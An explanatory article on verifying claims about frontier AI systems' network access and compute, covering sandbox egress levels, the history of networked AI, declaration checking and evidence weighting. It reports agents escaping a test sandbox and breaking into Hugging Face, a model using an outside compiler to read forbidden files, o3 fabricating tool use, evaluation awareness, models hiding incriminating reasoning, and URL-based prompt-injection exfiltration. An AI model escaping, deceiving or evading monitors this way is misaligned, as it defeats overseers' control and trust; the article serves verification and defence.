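# Verifying claims about undisclosed compute and network access for frontier AI systems

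## How AI systems reach the internet and the chips they run on

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the software and machines that run it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build such systems and run them in data centres that outsiders rarely see. This makes it hard to check which networks a system can reach and how much compute its developer uses. Compute means the computing work that goes into training or running a model, or the chips that do that work. People allege that some system has secret or unrestricted access to the internet, or that a developer has chips it has not disclosed. Developers state the opposite, for example that a system is isolated or that a model took a certain number of chips to train. Such statements are called declarations. The company that runs the machines is the operator, and an outside party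 that checks its declaration is the verifier.

Anyone checking such a claim first needs to know which hardware or software it refers to. "The AI is online" could mean several different things, and "the company has 100,000 chips" is not much clearer.

### The parts of an AI system

The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The file can't send anything by itself. To get an answer, serving software loads the weights onto chips, turns the user's words into numbers, runs the calculation and turns the result back into words. The output is text, images or sound, and it does nothing until another program acts on it.

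Tools are programs that act on a model's output. When the model calls a web tool, the tool searches or fetches web pages and returns text. A code tool runs programs the model has written, normally inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment where code can run without reaching other systems. The network boundary around the sandbox consists of the firewalls, routing rules and proxies (relay servers that traffic has to pass through) that determine what can leave. Outgoing traffic is called egress.

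Anthropic, which built a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that a sandbox must restrict access to both files and the network. (An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps.) An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's secret keys. Even if the network is blocked, an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

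The weights and the sandbox often sit on different machines. In the hosted version of Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes, each session gets its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), which exchanges messages with the model over a connection to Anthropic's servers. Customers also need a network to reach those servers, so a product on sale can't be physically disconnected. Calling it "isolated" can mean at most that nothing the model writes can cause traffic to go somewhere the operator has not approved.

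### One question, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a link into a chat with Claude and asks for a summary of the article. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a page of documentation for software developers, sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The model writes a short structured request containing the name of the tool and the address of the page.
2. Anthropic's servers fetch the page, or take a stored copy of it from their cache, and extract the text.
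3. The text goes into the conversation, along with the address and the time of retrieval.
4. The model continues from the longer conversation and writes the summary.

When an AI system retrieves something from a website, the request comes from a machine that belongs to the developer or its cloud host, and the website logs that machine's address. The model itself never contacts the website. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) describes a small experiment in which OpenAI's ChatGPT downloaded a file from a server with logging switched on. The request came from an address in Microsoft's Azure cloud in Iowa, under the software name ChatGPT-User.

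The tool also lets Claude fetch an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, for instance because the user typed it or a search returned it. This rule exists because a web address can itself carry information. If hidden text on a malicious page induced the model to request an address on the attacker's server with the user's password added to the end, the request alone would deliver the password. Anthropic warns that some risk remains even with this rule. Willison found a similar rule in ChatGPT, whose download tool rejected an address that had not yet appeared in the conversation.

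Search works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Web search* lists three actions a model can request: run a search, open a page, and find something within a page. A developer using the tool can also ask for the complete list of addresses consulted, which is often longer than the list cited in the answer.

A system with this sort of web tool can report this morning's news, but it has far less than open network access, which would let it send any kind of traffic to any internet address. It can't open a connection to a mail server or try passwords on someone's database, because the tool doesn't accept such requests.

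### A scale of network access

The most restrictive setup gives an AI system no network access. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* runs Claude's programs in a container (a walled-off part of a computer) that has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection. Claude can use the software libraries that Anthropic installed beforehand but can't download others.

That is a handicap for programming, since most programs depend on packages of existing code downloaded from public registries. One remedy is an internal mirror, a server under the operator's control that supplies packages so that the sandbox never has to contact the registries. ChatGPT's sandbox worked like this when Willison tested it in January 2026. Ordinary outbound requests failed, but the standard installers for Python and JavaScript packages worked, apparently because settings inside the container pointed them to a proxy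 run by OpenAI. One of the settings read "caas_packages_only". OpenAI had published nothing about the arrangement that Willison could find. The list of settings came from ChatGPT's own inspection of its container, which would be weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI has since described a research environment with the same design and the same abbreviation. The container could also hold files from the public web, even though its own outbound requests failed, because a separate download tool fetched them and saved them there.

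At the next level of access, the system can search a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting, meant for organisations with strict data rules, under which ChatGPT searches only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or cached. ChatGPT can't retrieve other pages, and the results don't always include the date of the copy. Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software can get the same effect by changing one setting of the search tool. Users can't easily tell whether they are getting live or stored pages, because ChatGPT may show no indicator for offline search, and Anthropic's fetch tool, which retrieves live pages, sometimes returns cached text.

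A proxy with an allowlist lets through requests to listed sites and blocks the rest. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the controls for cloud tasks in Codex, the company's coding agent. Access is off by default while the agent works. A customer can turn it on for a chosen set of sites, or start from a preset list of about seventy that programmers commonly need. The preset list includes github.com, google.com and microsoft.com, and anyone can publish files on GitHub. Customers can also limit the agent to the types of web request that read data rather than submit it. This would stop OpenAI's example attack, in which hidden instructions in a bug report get the agent to post details of the user's code to a stranger's server. The agent could still leak data by including it in a web address it requests.

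The broadest level is open access. Codex and Claude Code both have a setting that allows all domains, named "Full" in Claude Code. Claude Code's traffic still goes through a proxy that filters content, limits the rate of requests and records the hostnames requested, so "Full" is slightly less than open. Of the proxy's functions, the record matters most for verification, because an operator can leave the destinations unrestricted and still know what they were.

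### Several levels at once

A single system rarely sits at one point on this scale. Claude Code has a level called "None", which blocks the session's ordinary outbound traffic but leaves three channels open. Operations on GitHub, the code-hosting site, go through a separate proxy. Connectors, which link a session to outside services that the user has chosen, go through Anthropic's servers. The link to the model also stays open, because the agent can't work without it. Anthropic discloses all three channels in its documentation, but a person who read only the word "None" on the settings screen would wrongly think the session had no outside connections.

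In Codex's cloud tasks, setup scripts run with full internet access, and the agent starts only after they finish. The claim that the agent had no internet access can therefore be true even though its environment had full access a few minutes earlier.

Operators also combine levels in their own work. In an account of how it runs Codex in-house, OpenAI describes an allowlist for expected destinations, required approval for unfamiliar ones, and web search limited to the company's cache. Its research environment was more varied. OpenAI described that environment in an August 2026 technical report on an incident the month before, in which agents under test got out through a package server and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The environment, called "container-as-a-service" or CaaS, gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package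 installer available. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules depended on the dataset or workload. It intended some runs to have no internet or tool access. Others could install packages from internal mirrors, and others could get internet content through a centrally controlled service named WebCache.

So two agents in identical containers at the same company on the same day could have had very different access. Nobody could have answered yes or no when asked whether OpenAI's test systems were connected to the internet. They would have had to specify which run they meant and what the package server could reach, since a mirror that gets its packages from public registries has an outside connection even when the sandbox has none.

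### Chips, clusters and FLOP

Frontier models run on AI accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic these models need. A cluster is a group of accelerators joined by fast links so they can work together on one job. By 2024 the data centres that trained and served advanced models housed tens of thousands of accelerators, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the companies that supply computing power could help enforce AI rules.

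The usual unit for computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Confusingly, people use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, in FLOP per second. A chip has a speed and a training run has a total, and what connects the two is time. Take an imaginary chip that performs 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand of them, running flat out for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform

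10^15 × 10^4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP.

Twenty thousand of the same chips get there in 50 days. A declaration that gives only the number of chips therefore leaves the amount of compute open, and a declaration that gives only the FLOP leaves the size of the cluster open. (Real chips also fall short of their top speed, and an outsider can come at the total from another direction, using the size of the model and the amount of its training data.)

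AI developers use compute for training and inference. Training sets the model's weights, and for a frontier model it is a long job that occupies many closely connected chips. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. It consists of many smaller jobs, which the operator can spread over different clusters or countries. The same accelerators can often do either, so a photograph of a building full of them, or a receipt for them, does not show which they were used for. Headline compute figures also tend to be incomplete. A developer can accurately state the compute used in a model's final training run but leave out earlier experiments, failed runs, and all inference since.

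### Owning chips and using them

A compute arrangement is any deal or set-up that gives a developer the use of chips. The simplest is to own them. Heim and colleagues give Meta as an example of a company that supplies computing power mainly to itself. But data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent capacity from a cloud company instead, often one of the very large ones known as hyperscalers. These relationships can be close. When the study appeared, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with both Amazon and Google. Companies can also borrow or share chips. A firm that only pays to send questions to another company's model uses inference compute without controlling any chips. Heim and colleagues don't count sellers of this service as compute providers, so a compute total can depend heavily on the definition used.

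When chips are rented, the company that owns them is not the one that uses them, and each intermediary puts another company between the two. For example, an investment company might buy 50,000 AI chips and lease them all to a cloud company, which rents 30,000 to an AI developer and keeps 20,000 for its own products. A register of owners would list no chips for the developer, although it can use 30,000. Press releases could lead to an overcount. If the investor announces 50,000 chips, the cloud company 50,000 and the developer 30,000, someone who adds up the figures will count 130,000 chips instead of 50,000, even though all three announcements could be true. The developer could also truthfully say that it owns no AI chips, but a verifier would learn almost nothing from that about what it can train.

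Whoever runs the data centre tends to hold the evidence of how its hardware is used. Heim and colleagues point out that compute providers already have billing records and basic technical data on their customers' use. They judge that this is probably enough to estimate how much compute a job consumed and to tell large-scale training from inference, without reading the customer's code. They also judge that, as of 2024, a provider could not establish what data a model was training on without direct access to the customer's code and data. These judgements concern technical feasibility, and Heim and colleagues describe evasion by customers as an unsolved problem.

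Heim and colleagues also worry about developers that are, or nearly are, their own compute providers. Such a company could class its computing as internal use and never identify itself as a customer, so they want the same obligations to apply to it. If a developer runs its own data centres, its declaration and the usage records come from the same company, so nobody can compare the declaration with a separate firm's records, as they could if the developer rented.

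## How machine-learning systems came to be connected to networks

AI programs have used the internet since the early 1990s, and one of the first could act more freely online than most chatbots can today. Oren Etzioni started the Internet Softbots (short for "software robots") project at the University of Washington in 1991. The softbot took a request such as "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU", worked out the steps and carried them out over the network.

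### Softbots and NELL

The softbot described in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) could read from archie, an index of files on public servers; gopher, a menu system that competed with the early web; and netfind, which looked up email addresses. It could act through ftp, which copies files between computers; telnet, which logs in to a distant computer; and email. A planning algorithm chose which services to use and in what order, using the researchers' descriptions of what each service needed and what it returned. Netfind, for example, needed a person's city or institution. If the softbot had neither, it would search bibliographic databases for a technical report by that person, take the institution from the report and return to netfind.

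This comes close to open network access. The softbot could use only services described in the library, but Etzioni and Weld mention no firewall and no list of approved destinations. They worried that a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They wanted it to refuse destructive changes and tidy up after itself, but acknowledged that they had not yet implemented these ideas.

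The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), built mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, had a narrower job, which was to read the web around the clock and collect facts. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, report that it collected about 242,000 in 67 days, and they estimate that 74% were correct. Much of the reading happened offline, because one component worked through text from a stored collection of 500 million web pages. Another component sent live queries to the internet. It sent 5 for each of NELL's 123 categories (cities or birds, say) and 10 for each of its 55 relations (such as which team plays which sport), and fetched 50 pages per query. In each of NELL's 66 rounds that makes

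123 × 5 + 55 × 10 = 1,165 queries

and up to 58,250 pages.

The researchers fixed the number of queries, but the program chose the words from facts it had already collected. To find more cities, for example, it would send out the names of some cities it already had. This was harmless, but even a system built only to read the web had to send out some of the information it held.

### Watson and the proposal to keep AI offline

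In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful human players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM had announced that Watson would play without an internet connection, an early public claim that an AI system was isolated. People had reason to want that assurance, because a contestant who can look things up has an unfair advantage. IBM's stated reason was that the human players weren't connected either, according to Popular Science's *In Warmup Match, Jeopardy All-Stars Defeated By IBM's Supercomputer Watson*. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) also says the contest required the system to be self-contained, with no link to live web search.

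Watson's knowledge did come partly from the web, however. According to slides from IBM (2011), the engineers started with a set of seed documents, retrieved related web pages, extracted passages that made sense by themselves, scored these for how informative they were, and merged the best into Watson's text collection. Watson could read only that collection during play, so the claim that it was isolated covered the match but not what it had taken in before.

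These accounts all rely on IBM's statements, but an outsider could have checked them because Watson was a single machine. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* describes it as 90 servers in ten racks, and an inspector could have walked around the racks and followed the cables. An inspector could not check a commercial chatbot this way, because its customers reach it over a network.

Around the same time, some philosophers were asking whether people could control far more capable AI by similar means. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined what they called an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power to steer the future towards those goals. Confining it to a box, with no network or physical means of acting, would remove most of its ways of doing so.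 An oracle would still affect the world through the people who read its answers, though, and a very capable one might persuade its keepers to let it out. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

Watson fits the description of an oracle quite well, except that it isn't superintelligent. But an oracle doesn't have to be offline. The definition limits the system to answering questions, and it could still search the web for the answers. Nine years later, OpenAI built a system that did this.

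### Tay and World of Bits

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American, in March 2016. Tay could read the messages people sent it and, on Twitter, reply publicly through an account that Microsoft controlled. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within a day, users had induced it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay never exceeded its very narrow network access. All the harm went through a channel that Microsoft had opened on purpose, so a check for unauthorised connections would have found nothing wrong.

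A year later, in *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) set out to train agents to complete tasks on websites with individual keystrokes and mouse movements. In principle this is very broad access, because such an agent can do whatever a page allows a person to do, including filling in a form and pressing "buy". Live websites keep changing, which makes experiments hard to repeat, so the researchers recorded the traffic while people did tasks on real websites and used the recordings to build offline copies for the agents to work on.

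An agent using one of these copies would appear to be on the real site, but its requests never left the researchers' own machines. Screenshots and transcripts are therefore uncertain evidence of network access. A recording of an agent booking a flight may look the same whether the agent was using the airline's server or a stored copy of the site.

### WebGPT and the burden of proof

In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that looked things up before answering. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a text-only browser. The model receives a summary that includes the question and part of the current page, and replies with one command from a short list. It can send a search to Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or stop browsing. Software then carries out the command and writes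 a new summary. Any other text has no effect but still counts towards the maximum number of actions.

OpenAI thus controlled the connection through the list of commands. The model could write any text in a search query, but the query went only to Bing. It could reach other websites only by following existing links, so it could not compose an address with a message hidden in it.

The model had live access both during and after training, and Nakano and colleagues discuss the risks of this. They imagine a model that can fill in forms, which could edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer and then cite the article. OpenAI experimented with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a higher reward for answers that people would rate highly. If the model made such an edit by chance during this training, the reward would probably reinforce the behavior without anyone having to teach it.

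They judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, for two reasons. None of the commands could edit anything, and the model was nowhere near capable of obtaining more access than OpenAI had given it. (For the possibility that a more capable system might manage this, they cite a science fiction novel, Max Harms's *Crystal Society*.)

The part about the commands is a fact about software. An outsider with the code and a record of the traffic could confirm it, and it stays true until someone changes the software. The part about capability is a judgement about one model in 2021 and doesn't extend to its successors. Nakano and colleagues thought that as models become more capable, developers should face a higher burden of proof that it is safe to give them access to the web, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access early on. By July 2026,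 OpenAI's agents had got out through a package server while under test.

### Chatbots go online in 2023

WebGPT's results also gave developers a reason to connect their models to networks. People preferred its answers to those written by humans using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on the discussion site Reddit 69% of the time.

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a version of Bing with a chatbot that summarised results from across the web and cited its sources (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* explains that a component called the Bing Orchestrator generated a series of internal search queries, and the model worked from the results. Microsoft ran both the chatbot and the search engine, so it controlled the whole connection between them. Text could also reach the model through a sidebar in Microsoft's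 Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open, such as a long financial report. The sidebar could also draft a LinkedIn post, but the user did the posting.

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which were tools that ChatGPT could call. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes a browser, a code interpreter and plugins from other companies, each with its own rules for network access.

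The browser found pages through Bing and could make only GET requests, which ask a server for a page, so it could not submit forms. It identified itself to websites as ChatGPT-User, the name that appeared in Willison's server log almost three years later. OpenAI presented the name as a courtesy to website owners and also published the range of internet addresses that the browser's requests would come from. A verifier can use the name and the addresses to recognise the traffic that OpenAI has declared.

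OpenAI's code interpreter ran Python programs in a firewalled sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI conceded that this made the sandbox less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

The first third-party plugins came from twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. Each company wrote a description of what its plugin could do. When a user switched the plugin on, the description went into the conversation, so that the model could call the company's server when a request seemed to need it. OpenAI could decide which plugins to admit, but what happened after a call depended on the plugin maker's server. A product whose browser could not submit a form could therefore also include a plugin that ordered food. OpenAI's testers found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent and spam emails.

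The claim that "ChatGPT can only read the web" was therefore true of the browser but false of ChatGPT with plugins switched on, so whether it applied to a given conversation depended on what the user had chosen.

### Agents from 2024 to 2026

Developers then returned to the idea behind *World of Bits*, this time with live websites. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI's Operator, an agent with its own browser on OpenAI's servers, followed in January 2025. It could fill in forms and place orders, which OpenAI had deliberately excluded from its browser two years earlier. Operator instead asked the user for confirmation before it completed an order, and handed over control for passwords and payment details. In July 2025 OpenAI combined this kind of browser with a command line and links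 to services such as Gmail in a product called ChatGPT agent.

Other agents work in the user's own browser. Anthropic began testing one, an extension for Google's Chrome, in August 2025. It can act on websites where the user is already logged in. Its requests come from the user's computer and carry the user's IP address, so website operators can't use a published list of the developer's addresses to recognise the traffic.

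Connecting models to outside services also became easier. OpenAI had predicted in 2023 that open standards would emerge for this. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following year. Anyone can run a server that uses the protocol to offer tools to a model. The server's operator decides what the model can reach through it, and the model's developer may never learn what that is.

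Code sandboxes opened up more slowly. When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked, and customers could not enable access until June. ChatGPT's sandbox had no network access in 2023 but could reach package installers by the time of Willison's test. Because customers now choose the level of access, a statement by OpenAI or Anthropic about its coding agent's network access can only describe the default and the available settings. To find out what a particular agent could reach, a verifier would also have to ask the customer.

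### What became of the box

AI companies connected their products to networks mostly because connected products are more useful. They opened one channel after another and restricted those channels, for example with a read-only browser or a list of approved sites. Some jobs still run in isolation, such as code execution in Claude's container.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom themselves doubted that a box would hold a superintelligence, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual release would let it study how people used plugins and what went wrong. But access widened while the models were becoming much more capable, and Nakano and colleagues wanted stronger proof of safety in that situation. Such proof would have to cover both the restrictions in each channel and the model's ability to get around them.

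A network connection is now very weak evidence that a claim about an AI system's network access is false. In 2011, a single live link to the web during the match would have disproved IBM's statement about Watson, but a request from ChatGPT in a website's log is not evidence of secret access, because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT visits websites. To support an accusation of secret access, an investigator has to find something outside the declared scope, such as an attempt to log in to a stranger's database from a tool that supposedly only fetches pages. If the operator has declared that a system or a test run has no outside access, any outgoing connection still refutes that claim.

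## Turning a claim into statements that can be tested

Most accusations about AI systems are too vague to check. Before collecting evidence, an investigator should rewrite the claim so that it names the system, the version, the period, the kind of network access or the amount of compute, and the people who allegedly hid it. The new version should be specific enough that a believer and a sceptic could agree in advance on what would prove it wrong.

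The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, says that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. The scientists think outsiders could check a few things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, how the developer divides it between training and inference, and where the chips are. It therefore helps to restate an accusation in those terms where possible.

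### Two vague claims

Someone who says "the model is secretly online" could mean any of the following:

- In September, version 2 of the model received text from live web pages when people used it in the company's app.
- The sandbox where version 2 runs code could send traffic to addresses that the company had not approved.
- Version 2 actually sent such traffic.
- The company's managers knew this and told the public that the model was isolated.
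- The managers did not know, because the model had found a way out by itself.

The first statement is openly true of many chatbots. The second is about how someone configured the software and the third is about what happened. One can be true without the other, because a sandbox can have a hole that no program ever uses. The last two contradict each other, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. A screenshot of a chatbot discussing this morning's news supports the first statement but is almost no evidence for the fourth, which is usually what the person sharing it wants to prove.

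"The lab has a hidden cluster" also contains several statements:

- A building at a particular site held about 50,000 AI accelerators in June.
- The lab had the use of them, as their owner or under some other compute arrangement.
- The lab used them to train a particular model.
- The lab had made a declaration that should have included them but didn't.
- Somebody left them out on purpose.

The fourth statement fails if the lab has never stated its total compute, because the cluster is then undisclosed but no declaration is false. It also fails if the lab has said only that it trained one model on 20,000 chips, which is compatible with having 50,000 more for other work. Anyone who calls the cluster hidden also needs to specify from whom, since the lab's landlord, its electricity supplier and perhaps a regulator may all know about a building that the public doesn't.

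### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to stop governments from diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines safeguards as technical measures for independently verifying that states' declarations are correct and complete.

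For about twenty years, though, its inspectors worked mainly on correctness, checking the material at facilities that a government had listed. In 1991 the agency discovered that Iraq had a clandestine weapons programme. Its inspectors had been checking Iraq's listed facilities but had not been looking for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

The IAEA then spent several years working out how to give assurance about completeness as well. The result, in May 1997, was a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, under which inspectors can ask for more information and visit more places. The agency's statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, shows that it can make a finding about declared material without making one about completeness. For 78 states that had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, the agency concluded only that declared material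 had remained in peaceful activities. It concluded the same about Iran, while reporting no progress on the open questions about whether Iran's declarations were complete.

A verifier still needs a declaration to start from. An interviewee in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the US national laboratory PNNL, makes this point and adds that Iraq's declaration was not very reliable. Even an unreliable declaration is useful, because it commits whoever made it to details that may conflict with what inspectors find. In 1993, such conflicts led the IAEA's board to doubt that North Korea had declared all its nuclear material.

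Completeness is harder to show than correctness because it concerns everything that is not on the list. A verifier can test correctness by checking each listed item where the operator says it is, but to test completeness, the verifier has to work out where undeclared items could be and search there. Inspecting declared clusters can never prove completeness, although finding a single undeclared cluster disproves it.

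The best approach is usually to find a point that everything has to pass through. For compute, that means chip accounting, which compares the chips that manufacturers sold with the chips that developers declared. For network access, it could be a proxy on a sandbox's only route out, which can record every connection. The verifier then only has to show that there is no second route. That can still be difficult, as with Claude Code's "None" setting, which leaves three channels open.

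### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence supports a claim if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. How strongly it does so depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance if false)

Suppose that 5% of accusations of a certain kind are true, so that out of 1,000 accusations, 50 are true and 950 are false. An investigator finds evidence that turns up in 90% of true cases and 30% of false ones. It will turn up in 45 of the true cases and 285 of the false ones, so the chance that an accusation with this evidence is true is 45/330, or about 14%. Although a guilty company would nearly always produce this evidence, innocent ones produce it quite often too, so it is weaker than it looks.

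A second piece of evidence turns up 60% of the time when the accusation is true and 1% of the time when it is false. It would therefore appear in 30 of 50 true cases and 9.5 of 950 false ones, so finding it raises the chance that the accusation is true from 5% to about 76%. A website's record of a login attempt by a supposedly read-only tool might be evidence of this sort. An investigator could easily fail to find such a record even if the accusation were true, since the tool might never visit that website, but a login attempt would be hard to explain innocently.

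Failing to find a piece of evidence also changes the chance that the accusation is true, but in this case the first piece matters more than the second. If the first is missing, the chance falls from 5% to about 0.7%, because that evidence would nearly always exist if the accusation were true. If the second is missing, the chance falls only to about 2%. A test that is poor at confirming an accusation may therefore still be good at clearing a company, so investigators should decide which they are trying to do.

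If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the investigator can multiply their ratios (3 and 60), and finding both would raise the chance to about 90%. But ten articles based on one anonymous source count as one piece of evidence.

The weak point of this method is the starting figure of 5%, which is often little more than a guess. After seeing the second piece of evidence, someone who started at 1% should end up at about 38%, and someone who started at 20% at about 94%. I would not expect them to agree on the final number, but they can still discuss the ratio, so an investigator should report it separately.

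### What a thousand clean checks show

Verifiers often find nothing wrong. Suppose a system breaks its network rules in a fraction p of its sessions, and a verifier checks n sessions chosen at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no violations, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 checks with no violations, the bound is about 0.3%, so a service with a million sessions a day could still have up to about 3,000 violations a day.

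Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a failure that random checks could miss. An outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to read. If the true rate were one in 3,000, for example, checking 1,000 trials at random would have had a 72% chance of finding no such failure. When the partner searched its earlier results, it found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing.

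A result of zero failures is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. Zero failures in 50 trials would be consistent with a true rate as high as 6%, while zero in 5,000 would limit it to about 0.06%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

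The 3/n rule assumes that the check catches every violation. If it catches only half of them, 1,000 clean checks allow a violation rate of up to 0.6%. The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way during checks as at other times. This assumption is a growing problem with AI models, which can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that when Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A verifier can avoid much of the problem by sampling records of real use instead of staging tests.

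Finally, the rule needs a full list of sessions or machines to sample from. A verifier who inspects 1,000 randomly chosen racks in a lab's declared data centres learns nothing about a cluster that the lab left off the list.

### Which evidence to look for first

How far to trust a piece of evidence depends a lot on who produced it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that checking AI resembles arms control, where the information may be incomplete, sensitive or deliberately obscured. A rough ranking, from best to worst, would be:

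1. Records that an outside party made of something it handled itself, such as a website's log of incoming requests or a cloud company's bills. The accused company can't easily alter these.
2. The operator's own raw records, if an outsider can search them. They are usually the most detailed, like the records of test runs that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, but the operator may have lost or deleted some.
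3. The operator's public statements. Admissions deserve more weight than assurances, since companies have little reason to invent embarrassing incidents.
4. Signs visible from a distance, such as a new power line or a large purchase of chips. These tend to have several possible explanations.
5. Rumours, screenshots with no log behind them, and the model's own account.

Testimony from employees could fall almost anywhere on this list, depending on whether they give their names and bring documents. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes whistleblower protection among its four routes to verification, along with audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and mechanisms built into hardware. It also holds that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks.

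Hardware could make some of the operator's records more trustworthy. With attestation, a machine produces a signed statement about which software it is running, and the verifier relies on the chip's security instead of the operator's word. Harack argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors because all parties can check beforehand that it passes on only the agreed result, whereas an inspector may remember a trade secret. He thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Attestation covers only the machines that the operator has enrolled, so it can't show whether the operator's records are complete.

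### Asking the model

Many people test whether a chatbot is online by asking it. Its answer is weak evidence because the model can't directly inspect its network connection. It relies on its weights and the text in its context, which may include descriptions of its tools and the results they returned. A model also can't count the chips used to train it, so any number it gives is repeated or guessed.

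In April 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which found that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although the researchers had given it no tool for doing so. Asked for a large prime number, o3 gave one that was not prime and described tests it claimed to have run on it. When the user pointed out the error, o3 said it had miscopied the number from its terminal, but it had no terminal. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

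Transluce suggested ordinary explanations for that last answer, which, if true, would mean o3 had secret access to an outside computer. Training that rewards correct final answers may do little to discourage invented accounts of how the model reached them. OpenAI's system also discarded the model's earlier reasoning between turns, so when a user asked o3 how it had got an answer, it could no longer consult that reasoning and may have made up something plausible.

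Later models still do this, but less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The test used 500 prompts that called for tools the model did not have, such as a command line or a database. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing a tool or its results in only 26.0% of cases, and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic measured something different, which was how often the model's final report contradicted what it had actually done during training tasks. The rate was 0.18%, down from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 on the same set of environments. Anthropic's classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. (All of these are Anthropic's models, so they don't show how far OpenAI has fixed the problem in o3's successors.)

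The test with missing tools is closer to questioning a chatbot about its access, and it gives a rough likelihood ratio. This ratio assumes that a model with secret access would always mention it when asked to use it, and that a model without access would invent it as often as these models invented other tools. An investigator who starts with a 5% probability of secret access should then move to just under 7% after such a claim from Opus 4.6, and to about 26% after one from Mythos Preview, because claims from more honest models are better evidence.

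However, that calculation applies to an investigator who asks the model once. Screenshots that spread on social media are picked from millions of conversations. Even if a model invents secret access very rarely, some user will eventually get such an answer and post it, so the screenshot would probably exist whether or not the claim was true, which puts its likelihood ratio close to 1.

A model's denial is also weak evidence. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when the operator's instructions asked for it and the harm seemed low. An operator hiding compute or network access could tell its model to deny having it. Reading the model's written reasoning helps less than it used to, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

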